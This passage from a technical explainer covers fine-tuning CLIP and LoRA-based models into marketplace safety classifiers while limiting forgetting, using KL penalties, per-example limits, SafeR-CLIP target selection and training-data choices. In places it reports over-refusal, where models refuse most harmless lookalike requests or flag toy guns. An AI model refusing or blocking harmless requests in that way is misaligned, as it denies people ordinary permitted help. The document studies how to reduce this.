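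SAR preserves the relationships between classes and lets individual vectors move. On satellite pictures, CoOp's training had left the vector for "river" closer to "forest" than to "sea or lake". SAR turns each class's similarities to the other classes into probabilities, with CLIP's temperature $\tau$:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\cos(t_i,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{\cos(t_i,t_k)/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{SAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_i\,\|\,P_i^0\big)$$

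The $M$ classes include the trained ones and 200 related names written by ChatGPT-4o. $P_i^0$ contains the corresponding probabilities for hand-written prompts. The full method also averages several hand-written prompts and compares each class with a new random sample of 64 others at every step.

Like the nouns in Dynamic Outlier Regularization, the extra names need no pictures, so they can include harm types that have not yet appeared on the marketplace. On ImageNet, using 200 names added 26 minutes to a 40-minute training run, while using 50 added only 8 minutes and gave most of the benefit. The extra names do not slow classification after training.

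SAR helps less when the starting method is good. It raised TCP's accuracy on untrained classes only from 75.21% to 75.45%. For CoOp, Jung and Lee also used a higher weight on four of the datasets than on the other seven. A company with no examples of the harm it fears would struggle to choose that weight well. All three methods need a text vector for each class name, so a generative model needs a different method.

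### A penalty on changed answers

For a generative model, the developer can compare output probabilities. Let $p_0$ be the base model's probabilities and $p_\theta$ those of the adapted model. The loss is

$$L = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{uploads}}\big[-\ln p_\theta(\text{correct label}\mid x)\big] + \beta\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

The ordinary inputs, such as questions about lamps or washing instructions, need no labels. The base model's answers never change, so the developer can compute their probabilities once and store them. Security Tensors used a similar penalty, with the two distributions in the opposite order.

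Suppose a customer asks whether a lamp takes a standard bulb. The base model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%. After safety training with no penalty, the adapted model gives each 50%. The divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376-0.183 = 0.193$$

A gentler adapter that gives 70% and 30% has a divergence of only 0.026. Now suppose that this question is typical and that training can end at one of three points:

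| Result of training | Labels correct | Loss on labels | KL on ordinary questions | Total at β = 0.1 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adapter | 93% | 0.20 | 0.193 | **0.219** | 0.393 | 2.13 |
| Gentle adapter | 91% | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.243 | **0.266** | 0.497 |
| No change | 80% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** |

Bold type marks the lowest total for each weight. At β = 0.1, training selects the strong adapter, and the penalty has no effect. At β = 1, the penalty lowers safety accuracy by 2 points and removes 87% of the divergence. At β = 10, the penalty is too heavy for the model to learn anything. Real training can stop anywhere between these outcomes, but the developer still has to try several weights and measure the values in both columns for each.

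Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this trade-off for LoRA. They trained rank-32 adapters for text-only Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. Forgetting is the drop in the average score on six general benchmarks. The gain is the rise in similarity to the reference texts. The models scored about 81 on this measure before fine-tuning. All figures are in points, averaged over the four model sizes and seven seeds.

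| KL weight | Forgetting | Gain | Forgetting with web text added | Gain with web text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Training adds one passage of ordinary web text per example, and the model learns to predict the passage's next words. Combined with a weight of 0.001, this removed 82% of the forgetting without hurting task performance. Using three or seven passages per example reduced forgetting only slightly more, to 2.0 points.

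The penalty compares the tuned model with the base model on the task's own inputs, which is a poor choice for safety labels because the penalty can work against the label. If the base model gives "unsafe" a probability of only 40% on an upload that moderators labelled unsafe, training on the label pushes that probability towards 100% while the penalty pushes it back towards 40%.

The ProGrad experiments included a plain KL penalty of this kind on CLIP, with a smaller image encoder. With one training picture per class, a weight of 1 raised average accuracy from 59.46% to 61.52%. With 16 pictures per class, when the model had more to learn from the labelled examples, the same weight lowered accuracy from 73.49% to 72.01%, and a weight of 4 lowered it to 65.42%.

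A penalty on ordinary questions avoids that direct conflict. A soft prompt or adapter can learn to act differently on ordinary questions and safety inputs, although using the same few parameters for both goals may reduce safety accuracy somewhat.

Low divergence on the training inputs is also only weak evidence that other skills are intact. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that models with more divergence forgot more on one dataset, but the relationship was often reversed on another. Each comparison covered only six trained models, so neither result is firm. The developer should check the penalty's effect on held-out questions, including kinds the penalty never covered.

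### Limits for individual questions

An average penalty can also stay small when a few answers change a lot. If the probabilities stay the same for 99 questions and the probability of "yes" falls from 80% to 1% for one other, the average divergence is 0.032, about the same as for the gentle adapter.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, deal with this by giving each training example its own limit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter text model to refuse harmful requests. The training minimises the average divergence from the starting model on ordinary instructions, subject to

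$$p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \ \text{ for each harmful } x, \qquad p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \ \text{ for each harmless } x$$

Each example has its own penalty weight, which rises while the example breaks its limit. Easy examples soon stop affecting training, so the penalty no longer pushes them further than necessary.

| Type of limit | Harmless replies to a safety test | KL on ordinary instructions |
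|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 71% | 1.9 |
| Average limit, looser | 53% | 0.37 |
| Average limit, stricter | 78% | 5 |
| Limit for each example | 96% | 0.2 |

The model with individual limits refused every harmful request in a held-out set, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell by 5%. The other methods' win rates fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. The result for the stricter average limit varied by 30 points between runs, so its exact place in the table is unreliable. AlpacaEval used ordinary instructions, so it doesn't measure how the method treats harmless requests that look harmful.

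The marketplace could adapt the idea by limiting the probability of answering "safe" or "unsafe" to, say, 1% on every ordinary question in the training set. The limit would then apply to each question about toy guns or kitchen knives, even if there were only a few of them.

### Choosing what the model moves towards

Some damage comes from training a model towards an unnecessarily distant target. Safe-CLIP, the version of CLIP that avoids unsafe content, moves each harmful picture and caption towards one fixed harmless counterpart. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues found in *SafeR-CLIP* (AAAI 2026) that many of these pairs fit badly. For example, the training data paired a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake next to some fruit. Their method searches all the harmless captions and picks the most similar one, here a child sitting at a table with food.

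For a harmful picture with vector $v^*$, let $t^*$ be the original vector of its harmful caption and $\hat t$ that of the nearest harmless caption. The main loss for pictures is

$$L = \ln\!\left(1+e^{\cos(v^*,\,t^*)-\cos(v^*,\,\hat t)}\right)$$

The training loss falls as a picture's embedding moves towards the harmless caption and away from the harmful one. Safe-CLIP's loss also pushes the embedding away from every other harmless caption in the batch, including ones that would suit the picture. SafeR-CLIP removes this extra push and starts training with the pairs that need the least movement.

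The table's recognition column gives average accuracy on 11 ordinary datasets. The other columns show how often a caption retrieves the right harmless picture in NSFWCaps, the researchers' own test.

| Model | Recognition | Harmless caption | Harmful caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3% | 69.6% | 3.8% |
| CLIP trained on the harmless pairs only | 67.3% | 78.9% | 4.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 76.6% | 35.4% |
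| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 81.8% | 79.5% |

SafeR-CLIP kept 81% of CLIP's recognition accuracy, compared with 70% for Safe-CLIP, but it still lost 14 points. Training on harmless pairs alone, with losses meant to preserve CLIP's vectors, lowered accuracy by 7 points, so perhaps half of SafeR-CLIP's drop is unrelated to moving harmful content. All the models were trained with a single seed, and the main results don't separate the effect of nearer targets from that of the new loss or the order of training.

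The gain on harmful captions probably overstates the method's benefit too. Yousaf and colleagues built NSFWCaps from closely matched pairs, which suits their method. On the older test set with looser pairs, the score for harmful captions rose only from 14.5% to 27.9%, and for harmful pictures from 23.8% to 24.6%.

A safety classifier has to recognise the gun, so it shouldn't copy the goal, but it can use the same approach to choosing targets. For ordinary questions, the nearest target is the base model's own answer. For labels, the developer can test several pairs of words on the base model to see which it already uses correctly. If it gives the right word 70% of the time with "safe" and "unsafe", the starting loss is about 0.36, compared with 0.69 for a pair such as "A" and "B" that it uses at random. The model has less to learn with familiar words, but they may also be more likely to appear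 in ordinary answers. No study here tested that trade-off.

### Choosing the training examples

The marketplace needs to supplement its 3,000 uploads with ordinary images of kinds that sellers rarely upload, harmless lookalikes, and questions that call for an answer. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar mixture for text models, with harmful requests, ordinary requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. Even the simplest baseline in the paper is trained on all three. Two of the models described earlier, which were trained without such harmless examples, refused about nine in ten lookalikes.

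A few lookalikes may not be enough. If 30 of the 3,000 uploads show toy guns, a classifier that gets all 30 wrong loses only 1 percentage point of accuracy, and the developer may not notice. Showing these pictures more often in training, or giving them more weight in the loss, increases the penalty for misclassifying them. Developers should keep some types of lookalike out of training to test whether the classifier has learned anything more general. For example, they can train it with toy guns but no mannequins, then test it on mannequins.

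The base model should write the target answers to ordinary questions. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* used GPT-4o to write all the target answers, which is reasonable when the aim is a more helpful chat model. For a safety classifier, this would train the model to imitate GPT-4o, which is itself a side effect. The questions should be real, because Riemer and colleagues found that examples generated entirely by the model were too alike to reduce forgetting much.

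The third label suggested earlier for CLIP, "neither", needs varied training examples too. Suppose an X-ray scores 0.20 for "unsafe" and 0.18 for "safe", so that with only those two labels the probability of "unsafe" is 88%. If the X-ray scores 0.22 for "neither", that probability falls to 12% and the picture goes to a moderator. But if the X-ray looks nothing like the training examples for "neither" and scores only 0.15, the probability of "unsafe" stays at 88%.

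### Lowering the rank

Shrinking the adapter is the easiest change to make, but the evidence for it is the least reliable. Forgetting grew with rank in the object-detection study, but in Kalajdzievski's tests it depended mostly on how well the adapter fitted its task. Even the adapters that lost 15.4 points in the tests by Riemer and colleagues had fewer than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model.

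Putting adapters on fewer layers doesn't clearly help either. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small text model, on several classification tasks in turn. Forgetting was 2.9% with adapters on the last layer alone and 2.6% with adapters on all layers, which used 11 times as many parameters. LoRA led to less forgetting than full fine-tuning but lower final average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. The study used one LoRA configuration, so it can't show how rank affects forgetting.

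Limiting the size of the weight changes is more direct. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty on the adapter's weights. With its most conservative setting, the model kept 65.9% accuracy on its original tasks, compared with 60.9% for ordinary LoRA. As with the KL penalty, a stronger penalty reduced forgetting but also reduced or slowed learning. Smaller training steps, or training only some components, may have a similar effect with no extra overhead.

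### Which remedy to try first

The attached model needs a remedy only if it falls outside any of the margins the company set before testing. In that case, the company should detach the added part wherever it can, since this doesn't reduce safety accuracy. This is probably enough for the marketplace, which has a simple routing rule.

The next option, for inputs that need both a label and an answer, is a separate path or classification head. Its labels can be less accurate on harder tasks, so the company has to compare them with the labels from the learned prompt or adapter before choosing it.

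Regularisation is useful when the learned prompt or adapter must stay attached, or when a router sometimes applies it to the wrong customers' requests. If tests show that the adapted model answers ordinary questions with safety verdicts, the training set needs ordinary questions paired with the base model's answers. If the model flags toy guns, the training set needs harmless lookalikes. If a control trained to classify images as indoor or outdoor has the same side effects, a KL penalty or smaller update steps are more promising than better safety examples.

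Lowering the adapter's rank is the last step. It is worthwhile only if the smaller adapter labels held-out uploads as well as the larger one and changes fewer ordinary answers. If it labels the uploads worse, it may change fewer answers only because it has learned less.
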